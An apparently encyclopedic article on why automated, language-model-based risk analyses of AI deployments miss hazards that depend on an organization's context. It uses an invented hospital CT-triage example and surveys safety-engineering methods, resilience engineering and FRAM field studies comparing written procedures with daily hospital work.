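# Context blindness in automated risk analysis of AI deployments

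## Risk analysis, organizational context and the question

Automated risk analysis is the use of software, today usually a large language model, to identify the hazards of a planned system or score its risks. For AI products, it normally starts from a deployment description, a text or form that describes what an organization is about to deploy, for whom and for what purpose. The software turns that description into a list of things that could go wrong. Many of the things that do go wrong depend on facts about the organization, such as how many people are on shift, what they do when they are busy and whom they feel free to interrupt. Context blindness is the failure of an analysis to find hazards that depend on such facts.

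### An invented hospital

A hypothetical hospital buys an AI tool for its emergency department. When emergency doctors refer patients for head CT scans, the tool checks each scan for signs of bleeding or a blocked artery and ranks the scans so that the radiologist reads the most suspicious first. A generic risk analysis, one that would read the same for any hospital using the product, would list hazards that most people could guess. The tool might rank a scan with a bleed too low. It might work less well for kinds of patients who were rare in its training data, or patients' images might leak.

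Real lists for this kind of product look similar. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) names five risks: the software misses an urgent scan, flagging one patient delays others, someone uses the software on the wrong patients or with the wrong scanner, the device breaks down, and clinicians treat a flag as a diagnosis. The agency prescribed design testing and labeling for all five. The tests have to show effective triage, for example that clinicians chosen in advance get to the prioritized images sooner. The list is sensible for a product, but it doesn't cover how a particular hospital works through its queue.

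In the invented hospital, radiologists look at the queue only between reports. One radiologist covers the night, and the queue is short, often empty. When a scan with a bleed comes in, the tool ranks it first, but the scan still waits until the radiologist finishes the current report. It would have been next anyway, so the high rank changes nothing. Before the tool arrived, a worried emergency doctor would have phoned and interrupted the radiologist. Now the doctor sees the flag on the screen, assumes someone is already looking at the scan, and does not call.

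There is nothing odd about the radiologists' habit. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, note that many such tools rest on the design assumption that a radiologist reads a flagged scan immediately, although some radiologists may prefer to finish the current one. How much the habit matters depends on the length of the queue. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give formulas for a single radiologist who does not break off. If every kind of scan takes S minutes to read on average, with the random (exponential) spread that queueing models often assume, the average waits come to:

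- without any ranking: ρS / (1 − ρ)
- for a flagged scan, when the radiologist finishes the report in hand first: ρS / (1 − ρ_f)

Here ρ is the share of time the radiologist is busy, and ρ_f is the share spent on flagged scans. The examples here use 30 minutes for S, as Mastrianni and colleagues do, and assume that the tool flags one scan in ten. On a quiet night, when the radiologist is busy 10% of the time, the average wait is 3.3 minutes without the tool and 3.0 minutes for a flagged scan, a saving of about 18 seconds. These averages are a little misleading, because nine scans in ten arrive when the radiologist is free and the rest wait about half an hour, whether flagged or not. On a crowded day, when the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, the same formulas give an average wait of two hours without the tool and 26 minutes for a flagged scan.

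So the same product, used by radiologists with the same habit, is nearly useless at one hour and very valuable at another. The danger at night comes from a short list, an uninterrupted reading and a phone call that no longer happens, none of which is a property of the product.

### Hazard, risk and context

Safety engineers define "hazard" in different ways. *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it broadly as a "source of potential harm". *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines it more strictly, as a state of a system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. In its example of a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard because engineers can do something about it, while the wind that carries the material towards a town is part of the environment.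 The stricter definition suits the hospital better. The hazard is that a flagged scan lies unread while the emergency doctor believes that somebody is reading it. The accident, or loss, is the death or disability of a patient treated too late.

Risk also involves uncertainty. IEC formally defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which is not much help by itself. The level of a risk is a more familiar idea, combining how bad the consequences would be with how likely they are. To score the unread scan, an analyst would need to know how often a bleed arrives in the middle of a report, which is again a fact about the hospital.

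A sociotechnical system is people, organization and technology considered as a whole. Its organizational context is the staffing, workload, incentives, routines, authority and history of the organization that uses the technology. Product descriptions usually leave this context out. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that risk assessment has to include it because human, material, technical and social components produce harm together. The essay gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, where weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure contributed to the deaths along with the levee failure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that work on the most advanced AI models gives less systematic attention to deployment context as a source of risk.

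Analysts choose where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas advise engineers to draw the boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control. A customer's night rota is then outside the boundary for the company that sells the CT tool, but should be inside it for the hospital. A hospital project team with no say over staffing might leave the rota out as well. Because this kind of boundary exclusion leaves management, budgets, procurement or other organizations out of the analysis, analysts can miss a hazard even when they know the rota exists.

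### HAZOP, FMEA and STPA

Engineers had methods for finding hazards long before language models existed, and automated tools now borrow from those methods. They differ in what an analyst needs before starting.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a study leader takes a team of specialists through a system part by part. The team states what each part is meant to do (the design intent) and applies guide words to it, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late". Each guide word suggests a deviation from that intent, and the team asks what could cause it and what would follow. The technique comes from the process industries, where teams usually studied fluids in pipes, but it also works on procedures. In the hospital, the team could apply "late" to the step from flag to reading, and a radiologist on the team might say that this step is late most nights.

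The input to a HAZOP is a design representation, which is a drawing or other model of the system together with its requirements. According to the IEC, the value of the study depends on how complete and accurate that representation is. The IEC also observes that most documented design intents cover only basic functions under normal conditions. These design intents describe work-as-imagined, which is how designers and managers suppose the work is done, and this can differ from work-as-done, which is how people carry it out.

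Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) dates back to the military engineering of the 1940s. IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018) describes how analysts break a product or process into parts or steps, write down how each might fail to perform its function, and trace the effects, both local and on the whole. The input is therefore the breakdown, with a function for every item. BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis*, the British edition of the standard, says the method covers processes that include human action, so "radiologist opens the flagged scan" could have its own row in the table. If the analysts list only the parts of the software, however, they will find no failure to write down when the tool ranks the scan correctly and the list displays it, but the radiologist carries on as usual.

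Leveson and Thomas teach System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as a way to catch accidents in which every component works. It has four steps:

1. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, where the system boundary runs and which states of the system are hazards.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, and of the feedback that each controller receives.
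3. They look for unsafe control actions, such as an action that somebody omits, takes too late or stops too soon.
4. They work out scenarios that would explain why such an action might occur.

In the hospital example, the unsafe control action is that the radiologist opens the flagged scan too late. One scenario behind it is missing feedback, where the emergency doctor gets no signal that the scan is still unread. Analysts can identify this scenario only if their diagram includes the emergency doctor, the telephone and the radiologist's way of working, and somebody has to gather that information. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) first had to gather this kind of information when they tried STPA on three AI systems in *From Silos to Systems*. This took monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months for an insulin-dosing system, and eight interviews and a workshop with fifteen participants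 for image generators.

### How an automated analysis runs

An automated analysis usually begins with much less. Somebody at the hospital, or at the company that sells the tool, types in a description such as "software that ranks emergency head scans by urgency, for use by radiologists". The program compares this with a list of known risks or a collection of past incidents. In *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), a language model first reduces the description to eight features, such as the industry and the type of user, and a ranking model then picks the past incidents that fit best. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) starts from a catalogue of risk types and searches the web for evidence that each one applies to the use described.

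A language model then uses the matches to write hazards or short scenarios for the product, and in some tools it also scores their likelihood and severity. For the CT tool, it might write a paragraph about a missed bleed in an elderly patient and give it a high severity score. Other tools have the model follow one of the older methods. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model to carry out much of a modified STPA from a description of an app that recommends hiking trails. This produced 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50.

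At the end, a person reviews the result. Tang and colleagues let users change the scores, and Tirupathi and colleagues leave the judgment of relevance to human reviewers. Reviewers can add what the description lacked only if they know it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses a language model in STPA and in the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which maps how variations in everyday activities affect one another. The paper acknowledges that the model's help can skew which scenarios people consider in the first place and does not guarantee full coverage.

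A language model's risk analysis could still mention the unread scan. The habit of finishing the report in hand appears in published papers, and a good model's output may well include a warning that clinicians do not always act on a flag at once. But that warning would apply equally to every hospital that buys the tool. The hospital needs to know whether this happens in its own reading room at three in the morning, and the description it typed in has no information on that.

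### What would count as a structural limit

When an analysis misses a hazard like this one, the first question is why. The input may have lacked the fact because the radiologists' habit is an unrecorded practice, which appears in no document or log. Or the input may include a distorted record. If staff click on every alert just to silence it, the log will show that somebody "acknowledged" the scan within a minute. In other cases the input is fine and the method is at fault, because its list of risk types omits staffing or the boundary of the analysis excludes it. Sometimes the problem is in the organization. A night radiologist may have reported the hazard months ago to a manager who did nothing. That is an unheeded finding. Strictly speaking, nobody missed the hazard, so a better analysis might only produce a second report that is ignored.

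It also matters whether a human team would have found the hazard. This is hard to judge because people and software rarely start with the same information. A HAZOP team that includes a radiologist can draw on years of night shifts, while a consultant who has only the typed description is in much the same position as the language model. If the team does better than the model, the reason may be that people reason better about hospitals, or just that one of them works there. However, insiders may be so used to finishing a report first that they don't think to mention it.

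Some misses will disappear as models improve. If the description stated the habit and the model overlooked its consequences, a more capable model might catch them. A limit is structural if it remains however capable the model becomes, given the same access to the organization. For example, a second hospital could submit the same description, word for word, even though its radiologists stop other work as soon as a flag appears. An analysis that works from the description alone has no basis for giving the two hospitals different answers. If it reports the unread scan as an actual hazard, it is wrong about the second hospital, and if it leaves the hazard out, it is wrong about the first. It can accurately call the hazard possible at both, but then each hospital still has to find out for itself whether the hazard exists. More intelligence would not help, because even a brilliant human consultant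 would have only the same page of text.

The words "given the same access" matter in that definition, because this particular limit may vanish if the model can question the night radiologist or compare the time of each flag with the time when somebody opened the scan. The emergency doctors, however, stop making their telephone calls only after the tool has been running for a while and they have come to trust it. This is a later adaptation, a change in how people work that arises after the analysis. On the day of the analysis the doctors still call, so an analyst with access to every room and every log in the hospital could predict that they will stop, but could not observe it.

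## Theory: why practice departs from plans

The emergency doctors who stop telephoning the radiologist are dropping a step that no longer seems necessary. This breaks no rule, and most of them would call it common sense. Resilience engineering, the study of how organizations keep working safely by adapting to conditions nobody planned for, treats small adjustments like this as the normal way of working. Several researchers in the field, and two earlier writers on accidents, have tried to explain where these adjustments come from and why so few are recorded in documents an analyst could read.

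### Work as imagined and work as done

The distinction between work-as-imagined and work-as-done goes back to French ergonomics of the 1950s. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel (2017) uses it in *Can we ever imagine how work is done?* to argue that nobody can prescribe work precisely, in principle or in practice. Every instruction assumes certain conditions. "Read flagged scans first" assumes that a radiologist is free, the screen works and there is only one urgent patient at a time. Whoever writes an instruction has to imagine such conditions, and they vary more than anyone can list. Most industries can't control them, though makers of computer chips and medicines come close, because even small deviations cost them so much that control pays for itself.

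The engineer Jens Rasmussen had already given a second reason in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). Planners often write an instruction for one task in isolation, but the worker is handling several at once. The instruction also leaves much of the timing and choice of means open, so workers have to decide these themselves. Rasmussen concluded that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and pointed out that civil servants can go on strike simply by following them exactly.

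People settle such things through what Hollnagel calls the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. Checking and preparing take time away from getting the work done, and people rarely have enough time for both. When demand rises, they check less. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the shortcut becomes the normal way of working. *Where the rubber meets the road* (Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel, 2015) adds that most of these approximate adjustments turn out well and look "correct" in hindsight, while the few that turn out badly look like errors. The radiologist who finishes one report before opening the next scan is making such an adjustment, which saves time and probably prevents some mistakes in the first report.

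The gap between plans and practice is hard to see from a distance. According to Hollnagel, people easily correct their ideas about their own work because they notice mismatches while working, but their ideas about work done by someone else, in another place and at another time, get little correction. This applies to a hospital manager who writes procedures and to anyone who analyses risks from documents.

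Analysts can still learn a good deal from documents alone. Clay-Williams and her colleagues applied FRAM, which maps how activities depend on one another, to draft guidelines for two intensive care units. In Australia, one researcher found 22 activities in a written plan for managing beds. Many produced outputs that no other activity used, and some intended steps were missing, such as releasing beds for extra elective patients when the unit had room. Staff who followed the plan exactly could not have completed parts of it. In Denmark, clinicians spent an hour and a half on a guideline for moving patients to a medical ward. They realized that many steps unrealistically depended on a short-notice meeting between a doctor and a nurse from each department.

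The Australian gaps were in the text, so a capable language model should be able to find others like them. The Danish problem was that four busy people are hard to get together, which the clinicians knew from experience. A model could raise this as a question. But even when a text shows that staff cannot follow a plan, it doesn't show what they do instead, which may be the source of the hazard.

### What people say about their work

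An analyst can ask people about the work, and their answers are what the psychologist Steven Shorrock (2020), in *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, calls work-as-disclosed, meaning what people say or write about work, whether or not they do it themselves. It tends to differ from work-as-done because the speaker may not know the work, may find it hard to put into words or may fear the consequences of describing it. Shorrock also separates work-as-prescribed, the official rules, from work-as-imagined, what people think others do, because a manager may know that nobody follows a rule.

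A surgeon's account in *More views from elsewhere* (2017), a collection in the European air traffic safety magazine HindSight, contains all four varieties. Operating theatres that use lasers need a risk assessment and a written policy. Normally a supervisor from a distant site, with no knowledge of local practice, prepares the assessment when the hospital buys the laser, and nobody updates it. Where the policy is impractical, the theatre team develops workarounds. When the supervisor visits, the team assures them that everyone follows the rules to the letter. If there is an accident, the organization judges the team by those rules.

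This is one surgeon's description, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. It does show that a risk analysis can miss the context even when no software is involved. The supervisor had the authority to visit and ask questions, but still got the official version.

People can also answer honestly and still be wrong about what they do. In the same collection, a nurse consultant describes how anaesthetists ventilate patients too hard during resuscitation. They know that this is harmful and don't intend it, but they don't notice themselves doing it, then or afterwards. Observational data revealed the practice, whereas interviews would have shown only that anaesthetists know the guideline. *Proxies for work-as-done* (Shorrock, 2020) makes the general point that nearly all attempts to understand work rely on stand-ins for the work itself. Procedures, interviews and logs are stand-ins with different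 errors, and agreement between two of them is weak evidence if both come from people with the same reason to keep quiet.

### Drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen argued that the gap between plan and practice tends to grow in a particular direction. He pictured the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The organization goes bankrupt beyond the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, and crossing it may lead to an accident.

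Workers keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Managers push for lower costs, away from the boundary of economic failure, and workers look for less effort, away from the boundary of unacceptable workload. Together these pressures move the work towards the boundary of safe performance. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while they last.

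People might stop before the boundary if they could see it. This is difficult in well-designed systems because they have several layers of defence, so breaching one has no immediate effect. How far one person can safely go then depends on which precautions others have already dropped. In the invented hospital, finishing a report before responding to a flag is fairly safe as long as worried doctors telephone, and not telephoning is fairly safe as long as radiologists respond to flags immediately. Neither group can tell from its own experience that the other has changed. Rasmussen found the same pattern on a larger scale in the decisions that preceded the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where separate departments and companies each cut costs without seeing how their decisions combined.

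Rasmussen also argued that the control of a hazard has to be studied for a particular system or type of system. He wrote, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." An analyst who knows only the type of system could work out which way pressures push a radiology department, but would need measurements from a particular department to know how far it has already moved.

Drift does not explain why competent people inside the organization fail to raise the alarm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained this as the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers investigate an anomaly that the design did not allow for, find that it did no damage this time, and formally accept it as a tolerable risk. It then becomes the baseline against which they judge the next, slightly worse anomaly. Nobody has to conceal anything or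 break a rule, and in a culture with tight schedules, each decision looks reasonable to the people making it.

Normalization can therefore leave orderly records. Suppose the hospital's original rule is that a radiologist opens a flagged scan within 10 minutes. One scan waits 20 minutes without harm, and a review accepts 20 minutes at night. The next scan waits 30 minutes. Someone who reads only the latest review sees a delay 10 minutes over the accepted limit, but it is 20 minutes over the original one. A model with the whole series of reviews could easily detect the trend, perhaps more easily than the people who wrote them one at a time, so the obstacle here is partly a lack of access to the earlier reviews.

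### Systems stretched to new limits

David Woods, an American engineer and another founder of resilience engineering, starts from the assumptions that resources are always finite and change never stops, as Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020) summarizes them. One consequence is what Woods has called the law of stretched systems. When an improvement creates spare capacity, the organization uses it to do more or to work faster, and the system is soon operating near its limit again.

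The CT tool could trigger this. Suppose, as on the crowded day described earlier, that the radiologist is busy 80% of the time and a flagged scan waits 26 minutes on average. In the same queueing model, an unflagged scan waits an average of ρS / ((1 − ρ)(1 − ρ_f)), or about 130 minutes. A manager sees how quickly the flagged scans move and agrees to take scans from a neighbouring clinic, which keeps the radiologist busy 90% of the time. Anyone monitoring only flagged scans would see their average wait rise to just 30 minutes. The average wait for unflagged scans, including any with a bleed that the tool missed, would rise to almost five hours.

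*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) uses "resilience" to mean graceful extensibility, a system's capacity to stretch when surprises push it beyond its normal limits. Woods distinguishes this from recovery after a shock and from robustness against a wider range of disturbances. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse at those limits. Surfing Complexity's *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) describes how operators respond to a completely new kind of failure by improvising, working out what to do and changing the system while it is running.

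In the hospital, this capacity might be a retired radiologist who comes in when asked, or a senior nurse who knows which rules can wait. On an ordinary night, neither does anything that a log would record, so an analyst with a year of ordinary logs might overlook them. A manager might also cut them as waste, and nobody would notice either mistake until a very bad night.

Woods (2025), in *Risks Out-of-Control*, applies these ideas to AI agents, software that carries out tasks with some independence. He recalls the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which do what would be right in the world they model and cannot detect when they are in a different one. According to Woods, greater capability does not remove the danger, because people give more capable agents more authority, and the agents' mistakes then have larger consequences. He also expects the apparent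 benefits of new technology to "get hijacked", much as the manager in the example used up the time the tool had saved.

Woods attributes much of the risk to joint activity, where several people and several agents have to coordinate while conditions change. His main evidence is a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Automated systems sometimes masked one another's faults or overrode the crew, and pilots could be unsure which system controlled what. Because all eighteen cases involved trouble on aircraft, they provide little evidence of how often coordination fails among today's AI agents, but they do show that it can fail in ways that a test of one component would miss. Woods wants developers to test how people and agents work together after a disruption.

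A deployment description normally covers one agent and includes little about the others it will interact with. The model that analyses the description may also be literal-minded in Wiener's sense, since it cannot detect when the real hospital differs from the one described.

### Five ways a hazard escapes

These theories suggest five ways an analysis can miss a hazard that depends on organizational context. This classification is original to this reference. An analysis can miss the same hazard in several of these ways at once. The predictions below concern an automated analysis that starts from a deployment description.

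| How the hazard escapes | Would more data help? | Would a wider scope help? | Would a better model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded practice | Yes, if it comes from watching the work; further documents add little | Only if it brings in people who know the work | It guesses better but cannot confirm |
| Distorted record | Yes, from an independent source; more of the same record can mislead | Yes, if it covers the reasons for the distortion | Sometimes, by spotting contradictions |
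| Later adaptation | Yes, once the system is in use | Yes, if the analysis continues after deployment | It may predict the direction of change |
| Boundary exclusion | Not while the boundary stays put | Yes | It can ask for a wider boundary |
| Unheeded finding | Rarely | Yes, if it covers the fate of earlier warnings | Very little |

A better model can improve forecasts of an unrecorded practice only up to a limit. If radiologists finish the current report first in 60% of hospitals, and nothing in the description hints at which ones, the best possible forecast is 60% for every hospital. A weak model might miss the habit entirely, so improving it helps until it reaches that forecast. After that, observing one night in the reading room would add more than any increase in capability. The resuscitation example suggests that somebody should watch the work as well as ask about it.

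A large amount of data can make a distorted record seem more reliable than it is. Random errors tend to cancel out over many entries, but a consistent bias does not. If staff silence every alert within a minute, ten thousand entries make the wrong conclusion look more certain than ten would. A good model might detect that a radiologist "acknowledged" one scan while dictating a report on another, but only if it also has the dictation log. If everyone who keeps a record has the same incentive to tidy it, the records may not contradict each other.

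Rasmussen's pressures suggest that analysts can predict a later adaptation by asking which laborious step the new tool will make seem unnecessary. But neither a model nor a human analyst could predict which doctors would stop telephoning, or when, so analysts need to repeat the analysis after people have changed their habits. Even then, a fix can lead to another change. If the hospital installs an alarm for unread scans, for example, doctors may stop checking the list.

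Fixing boundary exclusion requires a wider scope almost by definition, but somebody has to permit it. Rasmussen's diagram of who controls a hazard runs from government through regulators and company management down to the staff and the work. A project team that buys software usually has access to the bottom of that diagram. Even if a better model prompts a request for the night rota and the staffing budget, the hospital can refuse. There is also no obvious place to stop widening the scope, and each further level takes time and brings in people who may not want to be studied.

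Developers of the most advanced AI models face a similar choice in their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize an earlier proposal for implying that arguments about organizational and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest that these arguments may matter more for highly capable systems, because a powerful and opaque system has a greater need for a safe organization around it. This is a judgment based on experience in other industries, but it fits Woods's point about authority.

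When a finding goes unheeded, the information already exists. An anonymous contributor to HindSight describes operating theatres where anaesthetists often sign X-ray request forms because the surgeon who should sign is already sterile. Radiology managers refused to believe that their own staff accepted such forms. A more detailed report might well have met the same response. The trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2026) similarly complains that companies audit whether workers have concerns but almost never trace what happens to those concerns. It recommends a known route for each concern, with a named owner, a response time and a reply to the person who raised it. An analysis could check for these features, so widening its scope might help.

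Sometimes safety work itself hides problems or makes people reluctant to hear about them. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even when it is not justified. They find it in the history of accidents and in everyday safety work. Feakins and colleagues describe a related problem, "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the organization had already decided.

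Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a serious hazard, and a review finds the system acceptable 95% of the time whether or not the hazard exists. After a favourable review, the chance is still 10%. If the review instead passed half of hazardous systems and 95% of the others, a favourable result would lower the chance to about 5.5%. Only the second review provides evidence about the hazard, although both might produce reports of the same length.

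By this measure, a generic analysis provides no evidence about which of the two hospitals with identical descriptions leaves flagged scans waiting. It may still be good evidence about the product, but a manager makes a mistake if they treat it as evidence about the night shift and disregard a radiologist's warning about a problem there. A more fluent model would not prevent this mistake, and a better-written analysis could even make the warning easier to disregard.

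### Objections and replies

Hollnagel contrasts two approaches to safety. Safety-I, in his account, looks for the causes of things that go wrong and tries to make people work as planned. Safety-II studies why things usually go right. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. If so, some of the criticism of conventional analysis misrepresents it. STPA, the method Leveson teaches, already includes people and their feedback.

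Leveson and resilience engineers disagree more deeply about human adaptation. According to Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design?* (2020), Leveson regards dependence on it as dangerous in itself and a sign that designers have failed to control the hazards. Resilience engineers think such dependence is inevitable in a messy system. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) presents an alternative to Safety-II in healthcare, the systems approach, and credits the systems approach with sharply lower accident rates in industries such as aviation.

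In the hospital, an engineer who follows Leveson might add a signal that tells the emergency doctor when a scan is still unread. A resilience engineer might try to preserve the telephone call. The signal has an advantage for generic analysis because it would work whether or not radiologists finish their reports first. Good design can reduce how much an analyst needs to know about a particular organization, but not eliminate that need. Somebody still has to be free to respond to the signal, and at three in the morning that depends on the rota.

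Another objection is that work-as-done is only one more description by an observer. Hollnagel partly concedes this by defining the term as "(descriptions of)" how people actually do something. *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done* (Hollnagel and Clay-Williams) instead defines it as the direct experience of those who do the work, which is supposed to be detailed and precise. The anaesthetists who did not notice how hard they were ventilating fit that definition poorly. If neither the observer's account nor the worker's is decisive, an analyst may seem to have no reason to prefer one to the other.

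Nobody has an unfiltered view of work, as the objection says, but some accounts are more accurate than others. For example, anyone with accurate times for when scans were flagged and opened can check the claim that radiologists open flagged scans immediately. The distinction between work-as-imagined and work-as-done still holds if "work-as-done" means the account that the best available checks support, open to correction. It is a somewhat weaker criticism, though, because a human observer on the ward can also describe the work wrongly.

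The most damaging criticism is that claims about resilience are hard to refute. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) calls the main tenets of Safety-II and related schools untested propositions and says that no peer-reviewed empirical evidence shows whether they are valid. He also complains that definitions of resilience keep changing and that the movement has no new practical methods. Cooper openly presents his paper as a position paper, and the work on intensive-care guidelines is at least a practical application of FRAM, although finding flaws in two guidelines does not show that fewer patients were injured. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) argue that safety science as a whole is stagnating for lack of empirical progress, and they want researchers to concentrate on describing work.

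The idea of drift is hard to disprove. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find earlier compromises and call them drift. If there is no accident, a proponent can say that the organization has not reached the boundary yet. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports that a computer simulation built on Rasmussen's ideas reproduces the behaviour he described. This shows that the idea is coherent, but the simulation was unlikely to refute it because the pressures Rasmussen proposed were built in.

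A fairer test of Rasmussen's account would start with a prediction, such as that radiologists will open a smaller share of flagged scans within five minutes as their workload rises. Researchers could then track that share in departments with rising workloads and in departments with steady ones. If, across many departments, it did not fall further where workloads rose, Rasmussen would be wrong about this kind of work. Graceful extensibility is harder to test, because researchers can observe the capacity only when something unexpected happens, and Woods presented the rules of his theory as "proto-theorems".

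Context blindness requires only that the documents and the work differ at the time of the analysis. If they do, an analysis can miss the unread scan even if no organization ever drifts and Woods is wrong about surprise. Researchers can check for this difference by comparing the documents with the work.

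## Field studies: written procedures compared with daily work

Researchers have compared written procedures with daily work in many hospitals by interviewing staff or watching them. Many of the interview studies use FRAM, the method that Clay-Williams and colleagues applied to the two intensive-care guidelines.

### How a FRAM analysis works

A FRAM model is made up of functions, which are the activities needed to produce some result. The analyst describes each function by up to six aspects. One function in the Australian bed plan was "plan actions for next day", and Clay-Williams and colleagues filled in its aspects roughly like this:

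| Aspect | Meaning | In the bed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it changes | Staff meet |
| Output | What comes out of it | Actions for the next day, including whether the first heart operation can start at 7 a.m. |
| Precondition | What must be true before it can start | There is a bed plan and a discharge plan, and the number of available nurses is known |
| Resource | The people and materials it needs | Nurse managers, two consultants and someone from surgery |
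| Control | What guides or limits it | Room for unplanned admissions, and the priority of each case |
| Time | Any time limits | The meeting is at 4 p.m., and decisions are due at 7 and 8 a.m. |

The analyst then looks for couplings between functions. The meeting needs a discharge plan, so another function must produce one, and the analyst draws a line from that function's output to the meeting's precondition. *Implementing structured follow-up of neonatal and paediatric patients* explains that couplings are possible relationships and do not describe any particular day. A function can depend on several outputs, each of which may also feed other functions. The modelling software marks aspects the analyst has left incomplete, such as a precondition that nothing in the plan produces. This is how Clay-Williams and colleagues found flaws in a plan that had looked ready for use.

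The next step is to ask how each function's output varies. It might come too early, too late or not at all, or it might be imprecise. If the discharge plan is late, the people at the 4 p.m. meeting have to guess how many beds will be free, and a wrong guess could lead to a cancelled heart operation. This is an example of "functional resonance", in which ordinary variations in several functions combine to produce a surprisingly large result. The result can also be good, as when a nurse who starts early makes up for a late delivery.

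To compare plans with practice, analysts build one FRAM model from the documents and another from what staff tell them. The interview questions follow FRAM's six aspects, for example "What do you do if the resources are not available?" Any function, person or coupling that appears in only one model is a gap. Language models can draft FRAM models, but if they have only the protocol, the model of practice will be guesswork.

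### Nine Dutch wards

Van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner (2026), in *Enhancing team process improvement through the implementation of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)*, compared protocols with practice on nine cardiology and orthopaedic wards in eight Dutch hospitals. They studied medication reconciliation at discharge, in which staff compile an accurate list of a patient's medicines and resolve any discrepancies. They interviewed 63 nurses, doctors and pharmacy technicians and asked each to check a summary of the interview. They built 17 models from the interviews and documents: one for the national guidelines and eight pairs that each compared a ward's protocol with its practice.

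The models of practice included more activities and more kinds of staff than the protocols, and followed a less linear order. When time or staff ran short, people relied on experience to balance efficiency against thoroughness. The same researchers' companion paper, *Daily practice performance (Work-as-Done) compared to guidelines* (2022), reports that these adjustments affected the whole process because the people involved depended on one another.

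Most of the gaps were ordinary. One orthopaedic ward had an outdated protocol, and staff passed on the real working arrangements only by word of mouth. On another, doctors had no set time for deciding who could go home, so nurses and pharmacy technicians had to do the reconciliation at the last minute. On a third, some nurses did not know they could check the patient's file to see whether anyone had ordered the medicines, so they kept telephoning the pharmacy.

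Eight of the nine wards proposed improvements, and three of those eight reported they had already made at least one. The ninth was satisfied with its current way of working. The wards' contact persons said that before the study they had been unaware of how much their teams adapted every day. Teams may need an outsider with a list of questions to notice such habits.

The study does not show whether any of this made patients safer. In *Can using the functional resonance analysis method, as an intervention*, van Dijk, Meulman and colleagues (2021) planned for wards to join in a random order, so that the researchers could compare safety indicators on wards that had already discussed their models with those on wards still waiting to start. During the Covid-19 pandemic, wards instead joined when they had time, and the researchers gave up measuring the effect on safety indicators. They also had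 to interview people remotely and could not observe the wards, which they acknowledge made them more dependent on how open and knowledgeable the interviewees were.

### How big is the gap?

McMillan (2026), in *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, studied how staff at a British animal hospital give drugs by infusion. The written procedures described seven tasks, while the FRAM model of daily practice had 43 functions (45 according to the abstract).

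This doesn't mean that the procedures left out 36 things, because analysts decide how finely to divide the work, and a more detailed model has more functions even if everyone follows the rules. The Australian bed plan produced 22 functions from its text alone. McMillan's model also includes background functions that a procedure might reasonably omit.

Some staff at the animal hospital departed from written procedures by doing calculations in their heads or using old versions of the dose calculator. Double checks ranged from thorough to none at all. McMillan learned this from an anonymous online survey, which 45 of roughly 100 staff completed. Anonymity probably made it easier for staff to admit to shortcuts, but it also meant that McMillan could not ask particular respondents for more detail.

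### What people leave out of interviews

The Dutch researchers interviewed an average of seven people per ward. If each person has a 50% chance of mentioning some practice, the chance that all seven leave it out is below 1%. If the practice is rarer or more embarrassing and each person has only a 10% chance of mentioning it, the chance that nobody does is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. So a few interviews should find most of what everybody does and openly discusses, but could easily miss a habit found only on the night shift. The calculation assumes that people decide independently what to mention, which is unlikely if they all fear the same manager.

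Answers also depend on what people take a question to mean, and a general question can get a much more reassuring answer than a specific one. Van Stralen, Schutijser and colleagues (2021), in *Tweede controle bij het toedienen van high-risk medicatie*, studied the second check that Dutch nurses are supposed to make before giving high-risk drugs by injection or infusion. Under the national guideline, a second nurse checks the drug, dose and patient at the bedside. In a questionnaire, 53% of nurses reported that they always or almost always managed the second check, but only 8% of those nurses always or almost always managed to go to the patient with a colleague.

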